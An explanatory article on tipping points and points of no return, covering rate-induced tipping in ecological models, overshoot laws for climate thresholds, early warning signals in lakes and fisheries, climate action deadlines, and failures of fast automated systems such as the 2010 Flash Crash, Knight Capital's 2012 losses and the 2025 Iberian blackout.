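*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) studies rate-induced tipping in a model of plants and herbivores. Rabbits, for example, eat more as small plants grow faster, but they avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators and can't reach the tops of tall plants. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the herbivores multiply and keep the plants short. If it rises quickly, the plants grow faster than the herbivores can eat them. The herbivores then eat less and their numbers fall, which lets the plants grow taller still. The herbivores die out because their food supply improved too quickly,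 even though conditions would have supported a larger herd at every moment.

In one simulation, the plants' maximum growth rate rises from 0.75 to 1.35 per day. The herbivores survive if most of the rise takes about 22 days, but not if it takes 11. If the rate stays below about 1.08, they survive however fast it rises.

The herbivores die out if a temporary surge in growth, such as a wet season might cause, happens at a speed between two critical rates. They hardly respond to a faster surge before it is over, and they keep up with a slower one. There can be three critical rates if the surge also passes a level at which the herbivores' stable state becomes unstable. Slowing a dangerous surge can then make it safe, but slowing it further makes it dangerous again, because conditions spend too long past that level.

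O'Keeffe and Wieczorek also asked when reversing the change would save the herbivores. After a fast rise in plant growth, a prompt reversal can work, because the herbivores are still close to their old state when the growth rate peaks. After a slower rise that is still too fast for them, they have already tipped by the peak, and reversing the change has no effect. In a simpler set of equations, though not in the ecosystem model, the researchers found cases in which the reversal causes the tipping. The system can follow the original change, but its resting state then moves back too fast for it to follow.

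### How sharp is the critical rate?

Several mathematical studies from 2026 suggest that a controller will not always have a single, known critical rate to stay safely below. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* explains that the critical rate is well defined when a system starts from a steady state. If the system is already oscillating, the outcome also depends on when in the cycle the change arrives. For chaotic systems, researchers can give only a probability of tipping at each rate.

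*Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang, Zheng and Altmann, 2026) showed that the boundary between safe and unsafe rates of change can be a fractal, with detail at every scale. Near such a boundary, slowing down slightly could turn a safe change into an unsafe one. Keeping the rate well below all the dangerous ones would still protect the system, but a controller could not find the limit by speeding up gradually and watching for trouble.

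*Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves that rate-induced tipping occurs in a population whose habitat moves far enough. It leaves open whether there is only one critical rate. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two populations survive together when conditions change at a rate of 0.01, but both die out permanently at 0.03. In an earlier model of the same kind, the collapse was only temporary. These results are all about equations, so they show what can happen but not how common it is in nature.

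### After the stable state has gone

When conditions pass a critical level, the system doesn't tip at once. Li, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, calculated how long it takes in the equation

*dx/dt = −λx² + p₀ − Vt*

where *V* is the speed at which conditions get worse and *λ* is a constant. At first there is a stable state, with the edge of its basin some way below. The two approach each other, and at time *p₀/V* they meet and vanish. The system still moves slowly at first, because it is near the place where it used to rest. It runs away completely after a further

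*2.338(λV)^(−1/3)*

Li and colleagues call this later moment the point of no return, and the interval before it a window of opportunity. If *λ* is 1 and *V* is 0.001, with time in days, the window is 23 days. If conditions get worse eight times as fast, the window is half as long. Li and colleagues cite experiments on physical systems, including a chemical reaction and a laser, as confirming a similar law for the delay.

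A real controller would have less time. The formula gives the moment *x* becomes infinite, so it assumes that the controller can reverse conditions instantly and by any amount. Suppose the controller can only restore the conditions from ten days before the stable state vanished. The system must then still be inside the basin that existed on that day, so the deadline is about 16 days after the stable state vanished, instead of 23. If the reversal takes time, the deadline is even earlier.

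Climate scientists make a similar distinction between a tipping level and a point of no return. *Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2008) defines the tipping level as the amount of outside influence on the climate that would cause a particular consequence if it lasted long enough. The point of no return is a state of the climate beyond which that consequence is inevitable, even if the influence weakens. Because ice and oceans respond slowly, the world could pass the tipping level for the loss of an ice sheet and still save the ice. But if the excess lasted for centuries, heat would penetrate so far into the ocean that recovery without dramatic effects would become unlikely.

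Hansen and colleagues considered the tipping level easier to estimate than the point of no return, since the Earth's past shows how the climate eventually settled under different conditions. The point of no return depends on complicated changes already under way, and they thought existing models made some of these changes too slow.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

How far and for how long can conditions go past a critical level? A simple equation gives the form of the answer. Near the threshold, let

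*dx/dt = x² + p*

which has a stable state only while *p* is negative. Suppose *p* rises to a peak of *R* and falls again along the curve *p = R − ct²*, so that it is above zero for a time *T = 2√(R/c)*. The system lies exactly on the boundary between recovery and escape when *x* moves in a straight line, *x = √c t*. Putting this into the equation gives *R = √c*, and therefore

*RT² = 4*

The system returns to its stable state if *RT²* is below the critical value and tips if it is above. An excess (*R*) four times as large therefore halves the time (*T*) the system can spend past the threshold without tipping.

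*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) derives the general law, in which an overshoot is safe if *RT²* stays below 16/*d*. The constant *d* describes how quickly the system recovers from disturbances near the threshold, and equals 4 in this example. The law assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system. If there are also random disturbances, they make the safety of an overshoot a matter of probability, and the system may tip even if conditions never pass the threshold.

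Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied this law to simple models of four parts of the climate. They imagined that global warming peaks and then settles at 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The time allowed above a threshold is then roughly

*4τ/√χ*

where *τ* is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at 1.5°C. The peak excess, divided by the distance from 1.5°C to the threshold, is *χ*. An excess as large as that distance is safe for up to 4*τ*, and one a quarter as large for up to 8*τ*.

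One of the four models represents the Atlantic overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents, with an assumed threshold of 4°C of warming. In one simulation, warming peaks at 5°C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The circulation collapses from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres a second and does not recover, even after warming has fallen far below the threshold. In another, warming peaks at 6°C but settles within 1,150 years. The circulation weakens and then recovers, though the recovery starts only after warming has fallen below 4°C.

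In these models, faster systems such as the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest can survive an overshoot for only decades or even years, while the slower ice cap and ocean circulation can survive one for centuries. Different warming paths can therefore endanger different systems. If warming peaks at 3.5°C and takes 350 years to settle, the ice cap disappears and the forest survives. If it peaks at 5°C but settles within 120 years, the ice cap survives and the forest dies back.

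These figures come only from deliberately simple models. Ritchie and colleagues used a single variable in all but the monsoon model and assumed thresholds in the middle of published ranges. The results also depend heavily on *τ*. If Hansen and colleagues were right that real ice responds faster than it does in models, the time allowed would shrink in proportion.

Other models suggest that the law can overestimate the permitted time. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) found that this time falls more steeply for large overshoots, so that an overshoot four times as large can cut it to between a half and a quarter of its original length. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found that the law can be badly wrong when the resting state also moves as conditions change. In one of their examples, the critical speed differed from the law's prediction by up to a factor of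 ten.

Parts of the climate also affect one another, and Ritchie and colleagues warned that this could lower the overall threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the law to some interacting systems. It gives a first estimate of when an overshoot is likely to be safe, but does not yet account for random disturbances.

Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) quoted two scientists on the 2021 study. Peter Cox, who co-wrote the study, said it showed that slowing and reversing climate change is always worthwhile. Lade, another scientist, worried that people would read it as permission to wait a century or more. The models don't support waiting, because an overshoot is safe only if people can end it in time. Ritchie and colleagues point out that available technology may be unable to cool the planet as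 fast as some of their safe paths require.

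## Warning signs and the latest date to act

To end an overshoot in time, people need to know roughly where the threshold is and how long they have left. For most lakes and fisheries, nobody knows either. People can look for warning signs in the system's behavior, or they can choose a goal and work back to the latest date on which action would still achieve it.

### Slow recovery as a warning

Suppose a fish stock can reach 1,000 tonnes, grows at 0.5 per year when it is small, and loses *U* tonnes a year to fishing:

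*dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x/1000) − U*

The equation is the same as for the weedy pond, but here people want the growth to continue. The stock can replace at most 125 tonnes a year, so a larger catch eventually destroys it. With a smaller catch, the stock has a stable level and a lower threshold, below which the fish die out. As the catch rises, the stable level and the threshold move closer together, and they meet at 500 tonnes when the catch reaches 125 tonnes a year.

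After a small disturbance, such as a bad spawning year, the stock returns to its stable size at a rate of

*0.5√(1 − U/125)*

The stock's recovery rate falls to zero at the threshold, an effect ecologists call critical slowing down. Because each disturbance has only partly faded when the next one arrives, the stock's ordinary ups and downs become larger and last longer. As the recovery rate falls, the stock's variance, the average squared deviation from its stable size, rises. Its autocorrelation, which measures how closely one year's deviation resembles the previous year's, also rises.

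| Catch, as a share of the limit | Recovery rate (per year) | Time to recover halfway | Variance, compared with no fishing | Year-to-year autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 1 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 2 | 0.78 |
| 96% | 0.10 | 6.9 years | 5 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 13.9 years | 10 | 0.95 |

These signs are attractive because a controller can look for them without knowing the equation. *Time scale of resilience loss* points out that thresholds are hard to estimate and vary between ecosystems that seem alike. However, many different systems slow down in the same way.

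The table also suggests a problem with using variance as a warning sign. If the catch rises by a tonne a year, the variance takes 94 years to double, and most of the increase comes in the last few decades. When the catch reaches 99 per cent of the limit, the threshold is little more than a year away, but the stock needs 14 years to recover halfway from a disturbance. That leaves too little time for the variance to reach the value in the table, or for anyone to measure it.

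### Adding predators to a lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, looked for these signs in a whole lake. A regime shift is a large, lasting change in how an ecosystem works. To cause one, they gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish. They compared it with a neighbouring lake where bass already dominated.

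The first lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more in July 2009. The bass bred in 2009, and by late August there were about 1,300 young bass. The small fish became scarcer, and larger plankton animals, which graze on algae, became more common. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

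Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. Late in 2008, slow fluctuations began to grow relative to fast ones. The variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far above that of the neighbouring lake. The recovery rate was close to zero for most of July 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. These signs appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. Scientific American's *Ecosystems on the Brink*, which identifies the site as Peter Lake, gives the warning time as 15 months.

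The weather probably did not cause the signals, since the neighbouring lake had the same weather and showed none of them. But Carpenter and colleagues had set out to create ideal conditions, with a slow change and very frequent measurements. The warning also came after the shift had begun, though before it ended. By the time the recovery rate approached zero, the bass population was about to grow sharply on its own, so a manager who only stopped adding bass might not have halted the shift. The experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it.

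### How much warning is enough?

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, had already studied that question in a model of a lake fishery, where predatory fish eat smaller fish that eat the predators' young. While adult predators are plentiful, they keep the small fish down, so their own young survive. If the adults become too scarce, the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the predators can't recover.

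Anglers can cause this shift by catching too many predators, and people who build houses along the shore can cause it by removing the fallen trees where young fish hide. Authorities can restrict angling quickly but can restore the shoreline only gradually. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch ten years into a shift caused by angling could still prevent a permanent change. If building was the cause, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift.

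Biggs and colleagues also tested whether statistical indicators, such as variance and autocorrelation, would give enough warning. The indicators increased greatly only once the shift had begun. That can be early enough if the authorities restrict angling at once, but it is decades too late to begin restoring the shoreline. In Devitt's *Study* (2009), a university news release, Carpenter says the trees take too long to grow.

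The fish stock in the earlier example behaves similarly. Suppose the catch keeps rising by a tonne a year after it passes the threshold of 125 tonnes. The stock declines slowly at first and lasts almost another 26 years. If the authorities can close the fishery overnight, they can in principle wait until shortly before the end. If they can only lower the catch by a tonne a year, they must begin within 13 years of passing the threshold. If they also need 30 years to prepare, they must decide 17 years before the catch reaches the threshold. In the decade before that decision, the variance rises by only about a quarter. Ten annual surveys are unlikely to reveal this rise, because an estimate of variance from ten measurements can easily be wrong by half.

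Real fish stocks may recover less easily than this equation predicts, because it assumes that any surviving fish can rebuild the population. Newfoundland's cod fishery collapsed in the early 1990s and had not recovered by 2009.

Knowing more about the system can make up for some of the missing data. Lade and Gross (2011), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions*, combined measurements with a rough outline of which species eat which and what makes each population grow or shrink. In one simulation, 15 observations were enough to detect an approaching collapse. They also sampled Biggs and colleagues' model once a year and got a clear warning, though possibly too early, whereas the variance of the same yearly data rose only during or after the shift. Their method depends on someone having already identified the relevant species and processes.

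Biggs and colleagues recommend working out in advance what level of an indicator should trigger action, instead of waiting to detect a change in it. They also argue that governments need to respond faster. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (2020) describes another lake model, which includes a municipality and 100 house owners whose poorly treated sewage pollutes the water. Policy delays strongly affected how long the lake took to recover. The study's lead author, Romina Martin, argues that managers may learn more from the social processes that affect a lake than from its ecological stability alone.

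### False alarms and missed ones

Carpenter's lake was a favourable case. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the indicators on long plankton records from nine lakes around the world, using one record of plant plankton and one of animal plankton for each lake. They first looked for critical transitions, the kind of abrupt change that slowing down should precede. Only four of the 18 records met their criteria for a critical transition. Other records contained abrupt changes that did not qualify.

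Most indicators then did no better than chance, even though the researchers had chosen the data processing most favorable to the indicators. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should look for ways to detect a loss of resilience without assuming a critical transition.

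Even a much better indicator could raise more false alarms than true ones, because most populations are not about to collapse. O'Brien and colleagues had 44 series of measurements that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Suppose an indicator caught 80 per cent of the transitions and gave a false alarm in 20 per cent of the other series. It would warn of 35 transitions and raise 48 false alarms. Closing a fishery at every alarm would be wrong more often than right, but it might still be worthwhile if a collapse cost far more than a closure.

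The opposite error is to treat the absence of warning signs as evidence of safety. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signs in either bird species, but questions how useful such signs are for natural populations. Researchers who test an indicator in a simulation can check whether the population crashed, while a manager has to decide before the outcome is known. Noise-induced tipping can also happen without prior slowing down.

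Fast changes leave less time for a warning. Pavithran and Sujith (2021) found this in an experiment described in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*. They blew air through a metre-long duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. Above about 600 watts, heat and sound reinforce each other and the air begins to oscillate violently, an effect that can destroy rocket engines. They raised the voltage at different speeds. Autocorrelation gave a warning well before the oscillations began, but variance rose only at about the time they started. The warning was shorter when the voltage rose faster, and the researchers conclude that it may sometimes be too short for anyone to act.

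When the voltage rose faster, the heater's power also went further past the threshold before the air began to oscillate. At 120 millivolts a second, the power was about 470 watts above the threshold when the violent oscillations began. An operator who relied on the absence of oscillations would have thought the duct was safe at nearly twice the power at which it became unstable.

More data won't necessarily make the warning signs clearer near the threshold. Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, tested indicators that assume very little about the system. In their simulations, the indicators generally rose before a transition but also became much more uncertain as it approached.

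### Working back from a goal

Controllers who can't rely on warning signs can still calculate a deadline if they have a model and a definite goal. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated how late the world could start cutting emissions and still have a 67 per cent chance of being less than 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures in 2100.

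A simple model reproduces the average and the spread of results from many large climate models. Running it thousands of times with random variations gave the probability of meeting the target for any path of emissions. For a 67 per cent chance, people could emit at most 424 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) from 2015 onwards. The budget for 1.5°C was 198 GtC.

Converting an emissions budget into a latest date to act requires an assumption about how fast people can stop emitting. Aengenheyster and colleagues assumed that emissions would grow by 1 per cent a year until action began. In their moderate policy, the share of renewable energy then rises by 2 percentage points a year from 14 per cent, and industry captures a growing share of the remaining emissions. Under this policy, 2035 was the latest starting year that kept the chance of success at 67 per cent or higher.

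The next table gives their latest years for starting to act and still limiting warming to 2°C under different policies. Carbon removal here means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, eventually at about 4 gigatonnes of carbon (GtC) a year.

| Policy | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables up 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| The same, with strong carbon removal | 2046 | 2042 | 2033 | 2030 |
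| Renewables up 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| All emissions stop at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

Reducing the accepted risk of failure from 33 to 5 per cent brings the moderate policy's deadline forward by 13 years. Carbon removal delays the deadline by seven years, and faster growth in renewables delays it by ten. Even if the world could stop all emissions overnight, it would have to do so by 2051 to have a 67 per cent chance of success.

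These dates are now mainly of historical interest because they start from the emissions and energy supply of 2015. For 1.5°C, the moderate policy had to start by 2018, the year the study appeared. If emissions had grown as the model assumes, people would have used about 130 GtC by the end of 2026, leaving roughly 290 GtC of the original budget for 2°C and less than 70 GtC of the one for 1.5°C. A current budget would have to use measured emissions and newer estimates of how strongly the climate responds.

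Several of the assumptions make the deadlines too late. Aengenheyster and colleagues acknowledge that accounting more fully for other greenhouse gases, or forbidding temporary overshoots before 2100, would shrink the budgets. They describe the dates as uncertain by at most a few years, but a change of a tenth or less in one constant, which scales the warming effect of emissions, moved the deadline for stopping all emissions by up to eight years, more than the time gained by carbon removal.

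The dates also mark when the cuts must start, so the decision to make them has to come earlier. An expert quoted in Science Media Center Germany's *Klimawandel* pointed out that climate measures need time for planning and preparation. Even the "moderate" policy was a drastic change. The renewable share had risen by less than half a percentage point in total in the ten years to 2015, and the policy required it to rise by two points a year, more than 40 times as fast.

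### Do deadlines help?

In this model, the chance of staying below 2°C falls gradually, by about four percentage points for each year the moderate policy is delayed, from 67 per cent if it starts in 2035 to 47 per cent if it starts in 2040. The "point of no return" is 2035 because the researchers chose 67 per cent as the acceptable chance, not because the climate reaches a tipping point that year. A faster policy could still meet the target if it started later.

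Much of this can disappear when a study reaches the public. A news release, *Deadline for climate action* (2018), warned that without decisive action by 2035, humanity could pass a point after which staying below 2°C "will be unlikely". But by the study's figures, starting the moderate policy a year or two after 2035 would still give better than even odds of staying below 2°C.

A deadline may also fail to make people act. People can take a deadline 17 years away as permission to wait, which was also Lade's worry about the overshoot study, and further effort can seem pointless once a deadline has passed. The release announced that the 1.5°C deadline had passed "unless radical climate action is taken", which some readers could take as a call to action and others as a reason to give up.

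Deadlines are useful because they make the effect of delay measurable. Under the moderate policy, waiting from 2035 to 2040 lowers the chance of success by about 20 percentage points. To keep a 67 per cent chance after waiting until 2045, the renewable share would have to grow two and a half times as fast. A carbon budget alone can't provide these comparisons, because it limits total emissions but doesn't account for how quickly people can stop emitting. Aengenheyster and colleagues similarly object to the usual practice of calculating when the budget would run out at current emissions, since emissions will change with political decisions.

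A government could use such figures to compare the cost of acting this year with the cost of acting faster later. The whole table is more useful for this than the single year 2035, because it shows how the deadline depends on how much risk people accept and how fast they can act.

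## Handing fast decisions to machines

A government can take years to decide when to cut emissions, but a share trader or grid operator may have less than a second to stop a runaway process. The usual solution is to have a machine do the measuring and correcting while people set its rules, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. The Gripen fighter could fly only because its computer corrected deviations faster than a pilot could. Such machines don't tire, and they respond within milliseconds to situations their designers foresaw. But in other situations they can do harm just as fast, and people may be unable to change the rules until the harm is done.

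### Share prices that crash in under a second

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps too quick for people to influence, in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times without rising, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, an average of at least a dozen per trading day. The two they show in detail each lasted 25 milliseconds.

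The sizes of crashes and spikes that lasted longer than a second fitted a power law, a statistical pattern common in price changes. When Johnson and colleagues added shorter events, the fit broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice a checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below these times the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which people no longer affect prices.

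Their model suggests why this phase should be rougher. Each trader picks from strategies based on the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have time to use only a little information, so their *m* is small. If *m* is 3, a hundred traders have to share 16 strategies, so many buy or sell together. If *m* is 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and traders rarely use the same one. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings about four times as large when *m* is 3, but only about twice as large when *m* is 10. Johnson and colleagues accept that their data may have other explanations, and that choosing between them may require knowing who made each trade.

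Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, favour an explanation of very fast price crashes and spikes that doesn't depend on machines. They looked for these events in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 2021, and compared the results with their group's earlier study of 2007 and 2008. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a crash or spike, a sign that few orders were waiting. The largest jumps also came after comparatively little trading. Henrichs and colleagues infer that traders, whether people or programs, cancel waiting orders, which leaves gaps between the prices of the remaining ones, and that the next order then moves the price a long way.

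The number of events counted rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021, when machines did almost all the trading. But 444 of the 2021 events happened in one airline's shares on a single day, when traders who had bet on a fall were forced into a rush to buy. The two samples also had only 81 stocks in common, so the rise is weak evidence about the effects of automation.

Their evidence on missing orders is more direct than the evidence for an all-machine phase, which Johnson and colleagues infer from the shape of a distribution and a simple model. On either account, no person can step in during the event. The effects can outlast the event. Right after most events the price stayed near its extreme, and 50 to 100 trades passed before it was clear whether the price would recover almost fully or only in part.

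### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Larger crashes can take minutes to develop, which gives people some time to act. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The company had set the program to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, when it traded partly by hand and used programs that considered price and time.

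High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell about 3 per cent. It fell another 1.7 per cent in the 15 seconds up to 2:45:27, while the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

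The company's staff had 13 minutes in which they could have slowed or stopped the program, but nobody could have done anything in the last second. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes that second from the records of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades. The price dropped by more than 1 per cent in about half a second. Some traders had left stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each one pushed the price low enough to set off the next. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers detected that further stop orders would move the price past a preset limit and paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter new orders but the system matched none. The price then rose by nearly 4 per cent in three minutes.

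Many individual shares went on falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and staff now had to check their data and decide whether to restart. Some shares had almost no buyers left. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Duffy believes orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. At 2:47:54 an Accenture share sold for one cent. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once traders had checked their systems and returned. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

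FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the fund company, Waddell & Reed, disputed that its trades had disrupted the market. Regulators had also considered early on that the fall in the futures price might be a result of the turmoil rather than its trigger. The feedback between volume and selling doesn't establish who was to blame, but the program's rule left out price, the one quantity that would have made it stop.

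### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 in a process that people could have stopped at any moment. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In the last days of July, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The switch that turned on the new software also turned on this old function. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, because Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005 and never retested the function.

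At 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing staff an error message that named the old function. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders without end. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At its average trading pace over the next 45 minutes, Knight would have passed that limit in less than a second. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no alarm and could not block orders, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began running the old function too.

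By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

The orders came too fast for anyone to check, but forty-five minutes was long enough for someone to decide to disconnect the system, which would have stopped them all. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it, so staff tried to find the cause first. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking such a procedure and for not automatically blocking orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

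### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

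Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises where equipment absorbs too little reactive power or lines are lightly loaded. Spain's operators could lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch these by hand. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when they produced less, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

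The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two bouts of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the oscillations had at times pulled the voltage too low. At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits, but then began to climb quickly.

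| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillations |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillations |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
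| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France goes down |

Generators have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The transformer trip and the loss of step were 22 seconds apart. The voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds.

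Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal cut off customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency, and could not stop a cascade driven by voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel as saying that more inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the grids in step either.

People had time to act before 12:32, though it is less clear that they had reason to. At that point about 58 per cent of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But pv magazine reported that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Some conventional power stations were also supplying less control than the rules required. Bialek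 (2026) argues that the rise in voltage was not unexpected and that the response was slow for technical reasons. For example, the transformers that adjust voltage are designed to wait before they act, to avoid needless switching. Saab had delayed the Gripen's warnings for a similar reason.

WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some generators had tripped, because their owners had no recordings of the fault.

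### Control before the event and during it

By 12:33 in Spain, as in the last second of the E-mini's fall, people could affect the outcome only through rules they had set earlier. Setting rules in advance can give people real control if the rules reliably bring about what they want. Reactors depend on such rules for emergency shutdowns. But the people who write the rules have to foresee what will go wrong, and the machine has to be able to enforce the rules. Spain's defences responded to frequency when the danger was voltage. Knight's staff were supposed to remember its $2 million limit, and Chernobyl's minimum number of control rods was a written rule, but no machine enforced either limit.

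Rules that are sensible individually can also cause problems together. A generator that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment, and a trading firm whose programs stop in a crash protects its own money. Both actions make the rest of the system less stable and push others towards their own limits. Testing one device or firm at a time cannot reveal this problem. In Spain, some generators also disconnected earlier than the rules allowed because their settings were wrong, so the panel recommends that grid operators check protection settings. It also recommends switching shunt reactors automatically, which should remove a harmful delay but adds another set of rules that has to work with the others.

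People can keep control during an event they did not foresee, but only if they have time, a way to intervene and someone who understands what is happening. Automation can take away that understanding even when there is plenty of time.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines the work that automation leaves to people in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator's remaining jobs are to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

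Bainbridge cites research that people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to something that rarely goes wrong. They also lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years supervising may have only a beginner's skill when something unusual goes wrong with the plant and they have to take over. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have this experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

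An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If designers gave a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, a person cannot check the computer's decisions in real time.

A well-designed controller can even hide a growing problem. Suppose an automatic cutter keeps the gardener's weed at exactly 50 square metres and can clear at most 10 square metres a day. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, it clears 5. If the water slowly warms and the growth rate reaches 0.2, the cutter clears 10 and the patch still covers 50 square metres. With any further warming, the weed grows faster than the cutter can clear it. The gardener could see the cutter's spare capacity shrinking for weeks by checking how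 much it clears each day, but would notice nothing wrong from the size of the patch alone until that capacity was gone.

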